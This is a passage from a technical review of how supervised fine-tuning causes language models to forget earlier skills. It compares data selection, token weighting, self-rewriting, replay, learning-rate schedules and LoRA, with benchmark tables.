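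| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

All three columns used the same prompts and number of examples, and the scores rose with likelihood every time. Most of the difference came from tests of chat, mathematics and coding, while MMLU scores changed by at most about three points. Both experiments compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they show which data work better but not whether any of the data caused degradation.

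### What perplexity can predict

Perplexity also seems to help in choosing between whole datasets. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. They used ten English datasets, usually with 1,000 examples from each. On many tasks and models, data with a lower perplexity under the base model brought larger gains. Perplexity predicted gains better than text length or similarity to the test questions did.

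A dataset's reputation was a poor guide to how much it would help. Alpaca generally helped, while LIMA, a small hand-curated set, helped less. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores. Models trained on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than those trained on 1,000, so a developer may lose little accuracy by discarding most of a dataset.

But ten datasets are a small sample for a correlation, and they differ in many ways besides perplexity. Harada and colleagues mainly tested the models without giving them solved examples, so some of the gains probably came from base models learning to answer questions at all.

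These results seem to conflict with the May experiments (*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*), in which perplexity was only weakly related to the loss. One difference is that the May experiments measured how much instruct models lost in mathematics after training on chat, while the other two groups measured how much base models gained. Perplexity also rises with details that no model could predict. Comparing answers to the same question reduces that problem, but the May teachers all answered the same Alpaca prompts, so the conflict remains. The evidence supports using perplexity to choose among correct answers to one question, but not to forecast how much an instruct model will lose.

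Training on the most likely answer may also teach the model almost nothing, because the loss is near zero when the starting model gives every token a probability near 1. Zhang and colleagues found that training entirely on self-written solutions lowered accuracy. They fine-tuned a base model on other models' solutions, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Mistral's accuracy on competition mathematics was 15.9% with the self-written solutions and 18.2% with the original ones. For Llemma, a mathematics model, one such comparison gave 21.4% with the self-written solutions and 28.1% with the originals. They blame a lack of variety in the solutions, though new errors could also have contributed.

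Perplexity should be used to rank answers to the same question, not to rank questions, because dropping high-perplexity questions would remove many of the hard ones. Selection can't help much if every answer comes from a weak teacher. In that case, training on preference pairs may make better use of the data than SFT.

### Giving some tokens less weight

Selection keeps or drops whole answers, but an answer may conflict with the model's predictions at only a few tokens. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such tokens using the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token and the entropy of its prediction, which is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. SFT data contained many tokens for which both were low, meaning that the model predicted a different token with high confidence. An example is "truncated icosahedron" where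 the model predicts "ball". The models' own answers lacked this cluster of tokens. When Diao and colleagues ignored the tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures during SFT, training caused almost no forgetting on their tests.

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) turns these tokens down instead of removing them. At each position t, it computes the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens v and uses it to weight the ordinary loss:

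Hₜ = −Σ P(v) ln P(v)

L = −Σ (Hₜ / ln 20) ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The entropy of 20 options is at most ln 20, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. Using 20 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary keeps the computation small, and the result has a correlation of 0.999 with the exact entropy.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the probability of the demonstrated token as the weight. Training treats that weight as a fixed number at each step. The two methods differ most where the model is unsure:

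| What the model predicts | Probability of demonstrated token | EAFT weight | DFT weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% on one other token | 5% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 20 tokens at 5% each | 5% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 95% on the demonstrated token | 95% | 0.07 | 0.95 |

Ordinary SFT makes equally strong updates in the first two rows. DFT and EAFT both weaken the update in the first row, but DFT also weakens it in the second, where the model has no firm prediction and may have the most to learn. EAFT's low weight in the third row does little harm, because the model already predicts that token well.

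Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three instruct models on 19,000 correct mathematics answers from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct. They measured general ability as the average score on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to.

| Starting model and test | Before | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| general | 81.1 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
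| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B-0414, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

(The paper gives 76.5 as the first SFT general average, but the three scores behind it average 76.8.) EAFT came within a point of SFT in mathematics and reduced the general loss by about two thirds or more for the Qwen models and by a third for GLM. Most of the 4B model's loss after SFT came from CLUEWSC, on which it fell 10.7 points. The benefit of EAFT was smaller for calling software tools. It raised the 4B model's target score by 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for SFT, and the model lost 3.6 points on the general tests, compared with 6.3 after SFT.

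Ignoring the confident tokens entirely was worse. When Diao and colleagues ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the 4B model scored 65.6 in mathematics, below its starting score. Some of those tokens evidently carried necessary information.

DFT did poorly in this comparison but has done very well in others. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, tested its probability-weighted loss on base models:

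| Starting model and training data | Before | SFT | Probability-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, NuminaMath | 14.3 | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 15.8 | 23.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical reasoning | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 |

Their explanation starts from the gradient on the model's token scores. Let P be the model's current prediction, δ the target with 100% on the demonstrated token, and w the weight. Ordinary SFT has the gradient P − δ, and a weighted loss has

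w(P − δ) = P − [wδ + (1 − w)P]

A weighted loss therefore pulls the model toward the mixture in square brackets, which combines the demonstration with what the model already predicts. When w is close to zero, the model learns almost nothing from the demonstration. That is useful if the demonstration is bad, but a low probability can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge SFT was supposed to supply. The Llama model scored only 22.6 on the medical tests before training, so it probably had a lot to learn, and DFT's weights limited how much it learned.

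Xie and colleagues fill the second part of the mixture with a blend of the model's own predictions and a teacher's. This gave the best average in all ten of their settings, including 52.7 for Qwen2.5-7B on the medical tests. The method requires running the teacher over all the data first. The teacher was usually the instruct version of the same base model, so a developer should check whether that version is already good enough.

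EAFT has a similar weakness when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model assigns 95% probability to an outdated fact and 5% to the correct one. EAFT gives the correction about a fifteenth of its normal weight, so training does little to fix the mistake. Diao and colleagues advise against using EAFT to correct outdated facts. Keeping full weight on verified demonstrations that the starting model gets wrong could avoid this problem, but they didn't test it.

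Any weighting method should also be compared with simpler changes. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* introduced another weighting method, TALR, but found that a smaller learning rate alone greatly reduces the loss of general capability. In Diao and colleagues' comparison, two of the three models lost more general ability with TALR than with plain SFT.

### Having the starting model restate the answers

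If none of the available answers is close to what the starting model would write, the model can write one itself. In self-distillation fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the starting model is given the question and the reference answer and restates the answer in its own words. The restatement replaces the original only if it passes a correctness check. In Mind the Gap, a 2025 variant by Zhao and colleagues, the model first tries to solve the question without the reference answer and restates that answer only if it fails.

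Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out a weakness in both methods. When the model writes its restatement, its prompt includes the reference answer and an instruction to rewrite it, but during SFT the prompt contains only the question. A restatement that is likely under the first prompt may still be unlikely under the second.

They therefore trained a rewriting agent, which is the starting model with a small LoRA addition, using GRPO. For each question it writes ten candidates, and each receives the reward

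r = c (1 + a f + b d)

Here c is 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rates the reasoning as sound, and 0 otherwise. The familiarity score f is higher when the original starting model, given only the question, assigns the candidate a higher probability than the other correct candidates. The score d rewards a candidate for adding variety to the group, and a and b are constants. A candidate with c = 0 gets a total score of 0, even if its familiarity score is high.

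Wang and colleagues trained the agent on 50,000 mathematics demonstrations from NuminaMath and OpenMathReasoning, then had it rewrite another 50,000 for supervised fine-tuning. Each cell shows the average mathematics score, then the average score on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. All three starting models were instruct models.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
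| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| SFT on original answers | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
| Self-distillation | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| Mind the Gap | 12.9 / 24.4 | 20.3 / 40.4 | 14.6 / 34.4 |
| Rewriting agent | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

Self-distillation reduced the 3B model's loss of general capability from 7.9 points to 4.9, but also removed two thirds of the gain in mathematics. The agent kept most of that gain and reduced the general loss to 2.0 points. Without the familiarity score, the 3B model's general average was 39.4, lower than with plain self-distillation, so most of the protection seems to come from matching what the model would write when it sees only the question.

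The agent's restatements also passed the correctness check more often (75% for the 3B model, compared with 66% for self-distillation). Self-distillation therefore left about a third of the demonstrations in their original wording, and these were probably the harder ones.

Training the agent took 38.2 GPU-hours for the 3B model, writing the new dataset took 1.5, and SFT took 5.8, so the whole process took nearly eight times as many GPU-hours as SFT alone. A developer can reuse the agent for later projects with the same starting model. The agent trained on mathematics also worked on medical questions. The 3B model fine-tuned this way scored 63.9 on those questions and kept a general average of 43.2, compared with a medical score of 64.8 and a general average of 35.6 after SFT on the original medical answers.

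These results cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues haven't compared the judge's decisions with human ones. A weak starting model can also introduce mistakes as it rewrites, so the rewritten answers need checking even if someone has already verified the originals. Rewriting can also remove part of what the data were supposed to teach. When de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show traits such as concern for animal welfare, the model's own rewrites harmed its GPQA score less than GPT-4.1's rewrites did, but taught the traits less strongly.

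### Mixing in examples of old skills

Better answers don't help with skills the questions never exercise. Replay adds examples of those skills to the training data. Developers rarely publish the data behind their instruct models, so people often use public datasets instead. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) tested eight of these on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each training set was 17% medical questions and 83% general data. The table shows four of the public datasets and an alternative the researchers built from the model itself.

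| General data | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard mathematics | Average of four tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, no training | 46.74 | 80.99 | 23.34 | 39.00 |
| Evol-Instruct | 45.76 | 82.52 | 22.30 | 38.81 |
| WildChat | 45.83 | 81.32 | 22.11 | 38.35 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 45.63 | 82.33 | 15.62 | 37.09 |
| GenQA | 43.33 | 80.43 | 15.41 | 35.91 |
| Reconstructed instructions | 46.73 | 81.93 | 23.29 | 39.21 |

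All eight public datasets lowered the average score, mostly because scores on hard mathematics fell, while the reconstructed data kept the average level. To build those data, Ding and Wang gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a question of the kind it had presumably seen in training. They collected 100,000 questions this way. Llama, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each wrote three answers to every question and each graded all nine, producing 900,000 answers and 2.7 million grades in total. For each question, the answer with the highest average grade went into the training set.

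A version that needs less compute may be nearly as good. With one ungraded answer per question from Llama itself, the average was 38.81, the same as with Evol-Instruct. Having Llama choose the best of its own three answers gave 39.06. All these differences are small, and Ding and Wang tested only one model. They also give no medical scores and did no run on medical data alone, so it isn't clear how much the model learned or how much loss the replay prevented.

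Replay can also use far less data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained instruct models on eight tasks in a row. Before each new task, the current model answered questions from the earlier ones, and the best-scoring answers joined the next training set. Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's score just after training on it to its score at the end of the series. It covers skills from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, not the instruct model's original abilities. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

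| Old answers mixed in | Amount | Final accuracy | Points forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 55.02 | 13.93 |
| Reference answers | 1% | 62.57 | 4.27 |
| Model's own, best-scoring | 1% | 65.45 | 2.29 |
| Reference answers | 10% | 66.08 | 1.37 |
| Model's own, best-scoring | 10% | 65.92 | 0.65 |
| Model's own, worst-scoring | 10% | 65.01 | 3.47 |

Even 1% of reference answers prevented most of the forgetting. The last row suggests that the quality of the answers matters more than their source. The model wrote both the best-scoring and the worst-scoring answers, yet forgetting rose from 0.65 points with the best to 3.47 with the worst. In the abstract, the researchers cite this poor result as evidence that the source of the answers, not their quality alone, prevents forgetting, but later in the paper they call the filter for high scores "the decisive factor".

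The source of the answers may still matter, since the model's own good answers led to less forgetting than the reference answers, but at 10% the reference answers gave slightly higher final accuracy. Selecting answers by score also changes which questions are included. The model wrote only one answer per question, so the best-scoring answers tend to belong to easy questions and the worst-scoring ones to hard questions. A proper test would compare right and wrong answers from both sources on the same questions.

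The paper reports similar results for Qwen3-8B, but these can't count as a replication. In the runs that selected answers by the model's own confidence, all eight of Qwen3-8B's task scores were exactly 2.58 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B's. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a uniform gap, which casts doubt on the paper's other figures too.

De la Fuente and Conmy's Qwen3-32B experiment is better evidence that the source matters. Adding answers to generic prompts helped when the model itself had written the answers, but did further harm when Sonnet had answered the same prompts. Quality and source both seem to matter, so the safest choice is to check the starting model's own answers and then replay them.

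A model's confidence in its answers is a poor substitute for that check. On one set of number problems, replaying the answers that Qwen2.5-7B was most confident about gave a final score of 59.57, compared with 65.03 for replaying reference answers. The model was confident in wrong answers to many of these problems, and replaying them reinforced its mistakes.

### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a small instruct model on 10,000 answers to 4,000 mathematics questions. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the 66% pass rate for restatements, which self-distillation reached with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

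| Step | What changes | Answers in the training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | – | 10,000 |
| Check the final results | 1,500 wrong answers removed | 8,500 |
| Check the steps | 500 faulty solutions removed | 8,000 |
| Keep the likeliest answer per question | 4,200 less likely answers removed | 3,800 |
| Restate in the model's own words | 2,500 restated, 1,300 unchanged | 3,800 |
| Mix in old skills | 400 answers added | 4,200 |
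| Weight the tokens | no answers removed | 4,200 |

After the correctness checks, 200 of the 4,000 questions have no answer left. The developer should check how many of these are hard. If 1,000 of the original questions were hard and 150 of those have no answer left, the checks have removed 15% of the hard questions but less than 2% of the easy ones. A stronger model could write new answers to the 200 questions, and these answers would go through the same checks.

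The 1,300 answers that failed the restatement check keep their original wording. Dropping them would make the data more familiar to the model but probably remove more of the hard questions. For replay, the starting model answers 600 prompts on coding, instruction following and other skills that the mathematics data don't cover, and 400 of its answers pass a check.

If the answers average 300 tokens, the final set has 1.26 million tokens. If 2% of these are confident conflicts, EAFT would give less weight to about 25,000 tokens. Restating the answers will already have removed many such conflicts, so weighting may add little afterward.

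It makes sense not to apply all these steps at once, because they overlap and each can weaken what the model learns. The developer can first train on the 3,800 verified and selected answers, then compare the result with the starting model. If the model has improved at mathematics and has not become worse at anything else, the remaining steps are unnecessary. If only its coding has become worse, adding a few hundred coding examples is a better next step than rewriting the mathematics answers.

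## Setting the learning rate and the length of training

Two runs on the same data can produce very different models if one moves the weights further than the other. The learning rate is the main control on this distance because it sets how far the weights move at each step. Its schedule, the number of passes over the data (epochs), and the choice between LoRA and training all the weights are secondary controls.

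### Why the size of the change matters

Let θ be the weights of the starting model, Δ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the loss on the pretraining text. For a small change,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

where g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves. Pretraining normally continues until the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term almost disappears. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write what remains as

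added loss ≈ ½ × (size of Δ)² × (curvature in the direction of Δ)

| Size of change | Curvature | Added loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.40 |

Halving the change cuts the damage to a quarter, and doubling the curvature doubles it.

The approximation fails for large changes. It also describes the average over all the pretraining text. A single skill can still have a sizable gradient when that average is near zero, which is how the gradient conflicts described earlier can arise. In addition, an instruct model has already moved away from the pretraining minimum. Because of these limits, the formula can't predict a benchmark score, but it is useful for seeing how the settings interact.

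### Why long-trained models can be easier to damage

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, because the extra training keeps improving the base models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the fine-tuned models can get worse even as the base models improve. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They took saved versions of the base model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of chat data. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, and 2% lower on the science questions in ARC, than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

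The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1B model. If this ratio is what matters, Llama-3-8B may be closer to the point of reversal, since its 15 trillion tokens come to nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer and colleagues leave open whether the reversal appears later in larger models.

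To find the cause, they trained much smaller models on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in models that had trained for longer. A conflict between old and new data can't explain this, because adding noise involves no new data. The longer-trained models were more sensitive to any change in their weights.

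Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace this sensitivity to the way pretraining ends. Take a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h and a learning rate η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the model overshoots further every time if h is greater than 2/η. With η = 0.1 it can settle only where the curvature is below 20, and with η = 0.01 the limit rises to 200. Developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into sharper places. (The optimizers for language models are more complicated, so the limit is only a rough guide for them.)

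SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B are useful for testing the learning rate's effect because their developers held it constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Both models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. From then on, SmolLM3 also forgot much more after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling rate drives overtraining more than the number of tokens does, though they don't claim to have proved causation. The number of tokens probably matters too, because in Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet the models trained for longer were more sensitive.

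Watts and colleagues tried to make base models flatter, meaning that nearby weights also work well. They used Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which takes a trial step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. They took an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, it forgot 31% less than a copy that had the same extra training with the standard optimizer. In models of up to 150 million parameters, a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting, even when the base model was slightly worse.

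Someone who only fine-tunes a model can't change how its pretraining ended, but can make the switch to fine-tuning less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. Moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss reduced the harm from overtraining, and so did mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text. These results also mean that a learning rate that was safe for an older base model may be too high for a newer one, so each new base model needs its own learning-rate search.

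### What larger models gain

Ability before fine-tuning has the opposite effect, at least when the data are good. Besides the 8B and 14B models described earlier, Ren and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 base models on the same correct mathematics solutions with long chains of thought. The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning, and the average length of the coding answers at the end of training.

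| Starting model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Coding answer, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 28,900 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 22,200 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 17,200 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 12,500 |

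The 14B model improved on every benchmark here, while the 1.7B model got slightly worse on all of them except MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 22.0 to 33.7. The smaller model learned to write long answers but often failed to end them. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then rechecked them dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to this kind of ability. InternLM2.5-20B-Base is larger than any of the Qwen models but started with lower scores than the 14B Qwen model. It gained 27 points on MATH-500 and lost 4 on IFEval. Size also doesn't protect a model from bad settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that some settings caused catastrophic forgetting in Qwen2.5-14B, as in the 7B model, while others gave similar gains with little or no loss.

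### Choosing the learning rate

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter base models at different learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates had forgotten more. The change in a model's internal representations grew in proportion to the step size, but the drop in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and moves the representations by 1 unit, while a step twice as large lowers it by 0.16 and moves them by 2. Lowering the loss by 0.8 then takes eight small steps, which move the representations by 8 units, or five large steps, which move them by 10.

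A low training loss doesn't guarantee a good test score, so this doesn't show how much a lower rate reduces the gain in the new skill. Joshi and colleagues measured both the new skill and older ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or US bar exam questions, with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step). They then averaged the change across nine kinds of older skill. The table compares three ways of choosing among the SFT runs. Each cell gives the gain on the new skill, and the first two columns also give the average loss on the old ones.

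| New skill | Best total of gain and loss | Best gain alone | Best gain with at most 2 points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 | 34.6 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.7 | 25.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 |

In chemistry, giving up the last 2 points of gain avoided a 7-point loss elsewhere, but on the bar exam, keeping the old skills meant giving up more than two thirds of the gain.

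Joshi and colleagues also reran the setting in which Chen and colleagues had found the heaviest forgetting from SFT, training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. Some of the advantage that Chen and colleagues attributed to on-policy data therefore came from the training settings. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in self-SFT, but it limited the gain in the new skill. Batch size may partly explain the different results. Joshi and colleagues often paired low learning rates with small batches, which give the model more training steps per epoch. Below the learning rate at which heavy forgetting began, smaller batches generally matched or improved the gain without increasing forgetting.

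On-policy training still helped on the bar exam. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) has the model write its own answers and trains it to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy that can see the demonstration. This differs from the self-distillation described earlier, which rewrites the demonstrations. SDFT gained 26.7 points on the exam and lost 5.4 elsewhere, both better than SFT. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but like SFT, it could cause severe forgetting if the rate was too high.

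There is no rate that is safe for every model. The sweeps in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) differ between models and tasks, and include updates that harmed old skills without improving the new one. Joshi and colleagues suggest a search that needs few runs:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If the old skills lose more than 2 points on average, try the lower rates next. Otherwise, try the higher ones.
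3. Keep halving the list until no rates remain, and choose the run with the best total of gain and loss.
4. Try the next larger batch size at that rate, and continue only if the total improves.

When they applied this method afterward to their own results, it needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best SFT run for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it picked a run 2.7 points worse than the best. Using only three tests of old skills (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful prompts) led to the same choices as using all nine categories.

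The tests are necessary because Joshi and colleagues also tracked the training loss and how far the weights had moved, and neither distinguished the runs with heavy forgetting from the others. This is compatible with the curvature formula, because moving the weights the same distance does more harm in some directions than in others.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, are less optimistic about small rates. They propose FINCH, a schedule that lowers the rate when the training loss is high:

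ηᵢ = min( η_base / √(L̄ᵢ + ε), η_max )

L̄ᵢ is a running average of the loss at step i, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and η_max is the maximum learning rate. With η_base at 0.00001, a loss of 4 gives a learning rate of 0.000005, a loss of 1 gives 0.00001, and a loss of 0.25 gives 0.00002. Every token keeps its normal weight within a batch, so surprising tokens still contribute.

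The formula comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks:

ΔL_old ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and L is the loss on the current batch. A high loss allows a large gradient, which allows a large change. Setting η in proportion to 1/√L keeps the bound constant throughout training. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient, so the proof can't be used to support the experimental results.

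In the clearest comparison, models learned facts about 200 invented authors. Each cell shows accuracy on questions about those authors, then the average change on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and IFEval.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
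| SFT with a penalty on weight change | 83.5 / −5.4 | 82.8 / −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −7.4 | 82.0 / −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

The small learning rate kept only 41% of ordinary SFT's gain for Qwen and 55% for Llama. FINCH kept all or nearly all of it with little forgetting. The summed losses over three tasks and both models fell from 61.9 points to 3.9.

The kind of task explains part of the disagreement. A model can't infer an invented author's biography, so it has to learn text to which it assigns very low probability. The bar exam also requires specific knowledge, and Joshi and colleagues' low-forgetting settings gained least on it. A model that already has most of what a task needs can probably learn the task with much smaller changes.

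Prashant and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest new-task score for each method they compared with FINCH. Joshi and colleagues showed that this rule can select an SFT run that loses many points on old skills for a small gain on the new task, so a learning rate between those in the two SFT rows might have done much better than either. A fair comparison would search over learning rates for both SFT and FINCH and judge the runs on gain and retention together. The old-skill tests in the table also include no benchmark devoted to mathematics or coding, and most of the losses in Joshi and colleagues' runs were on tests where the model has to write its answer.

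For now, it makes sense to try scaling an ordinary learning rate schedule by different constants first, and to try FINCH if every rate at which the model learns the task also causes forgetting.

### Schedule and number of epochs

A typical schedule raises the learning rate from zero over the first steps (warmup) and then lowers it gradually, often along a cosine curve. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of this decline by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the long chains of thought for 16 epochs instead of eight. With cosine decay and a peak rate of 0.00005, the extra epochs made little difference: the final coding score rose from 55.1 to 58.0, and the IFEval score fell from 68.9 to 65.6. When they held the rate constant after warmup, some skills outside mathematics declined late in training. At a constant 0.0001, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. A declining rate therefore gives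 some protection against training for too long.

For long chains of thought, which are hard to learn in one pass, repeating data can be better than adding more. With the number of steps and the batch size fixed, eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 59.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 51.7 on LiveCodeBench, while one epoch on 20,000 examples gave 46.8 and 45.4. This may not hold for short or easy data. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, extra epochs on such data raised the SFT score but left the model worse after reinforcement learning.

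Training for fewer epochs is not a substitute for lowering the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues saw heavy forgetting begin early in training, so stopping sooner wouldn't have prevented it. More epochs couldn't fully make up for a low rate either. A third epoch improved the new skill slightly, but a higher rate achieved more in two.

### LoRA or full training

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change but not the size of the change, so a large change along a few sensitive directions can still do a great deal of damage.

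Models fine-tuned with LoRA still lost capability in three studies. In Prashant and colleagues' experiment, LoRA caused less forgetting than full training but far more than FINCH. De la Fuente and Conmy found similar losses on GPQA-Diamond with LoRA and with full training on Claude's answers. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that LoRA can badly degrade Qwen instruct models even with very small datasets and relatively few steps.

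They nearly eliminated the problem by penalizing KL divergence from the starting model and replaying ordinary text from an open collection similar to the pretraining data. The penalty discourages changes in the model's predictions rather than its weights. The two additions needed only modest extra computing.

LoRA is still a sensible first choice when memory is limited, and a developer can remove the added weights to get the original model back. But it needs the same search over learning rates and the same tests of existing skills as full fine-tuning, and that search and testing matter more than which of the two methods the developer chooses.

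### Scores that fall and then recover

A low score early in training doesn't always mean a setting is wrong. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long chains of thought for eight epochs of 80 steps each. Here is how the model changed during training, averaged over three runs.

| Step | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | GPQA answer, tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
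| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Every score fell sharply by step 20 but ended above its starting value. Instruction following took the longest to recover and was still below its starting score after two epochs. Anyone who stopped training after one epoch would have reported that SFT on mathematics harms instruction following.

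The last column suggests that at step 20 the model had learned to write at length but not yet to reach a conclusion. If the answers that did finish were still about 1,000 tokens long, an average of 23,300 means that about 70% ran into the 32,768-token limit. Later, the answers became shorter as they became more accurate. Ren and colleagues therefore treat answer length as a rough sign of the stage of training. Replacing the mathematics data with chains of thought about code gave the same pattern, with the coding score falling to 16.2 before rising to 66.9.

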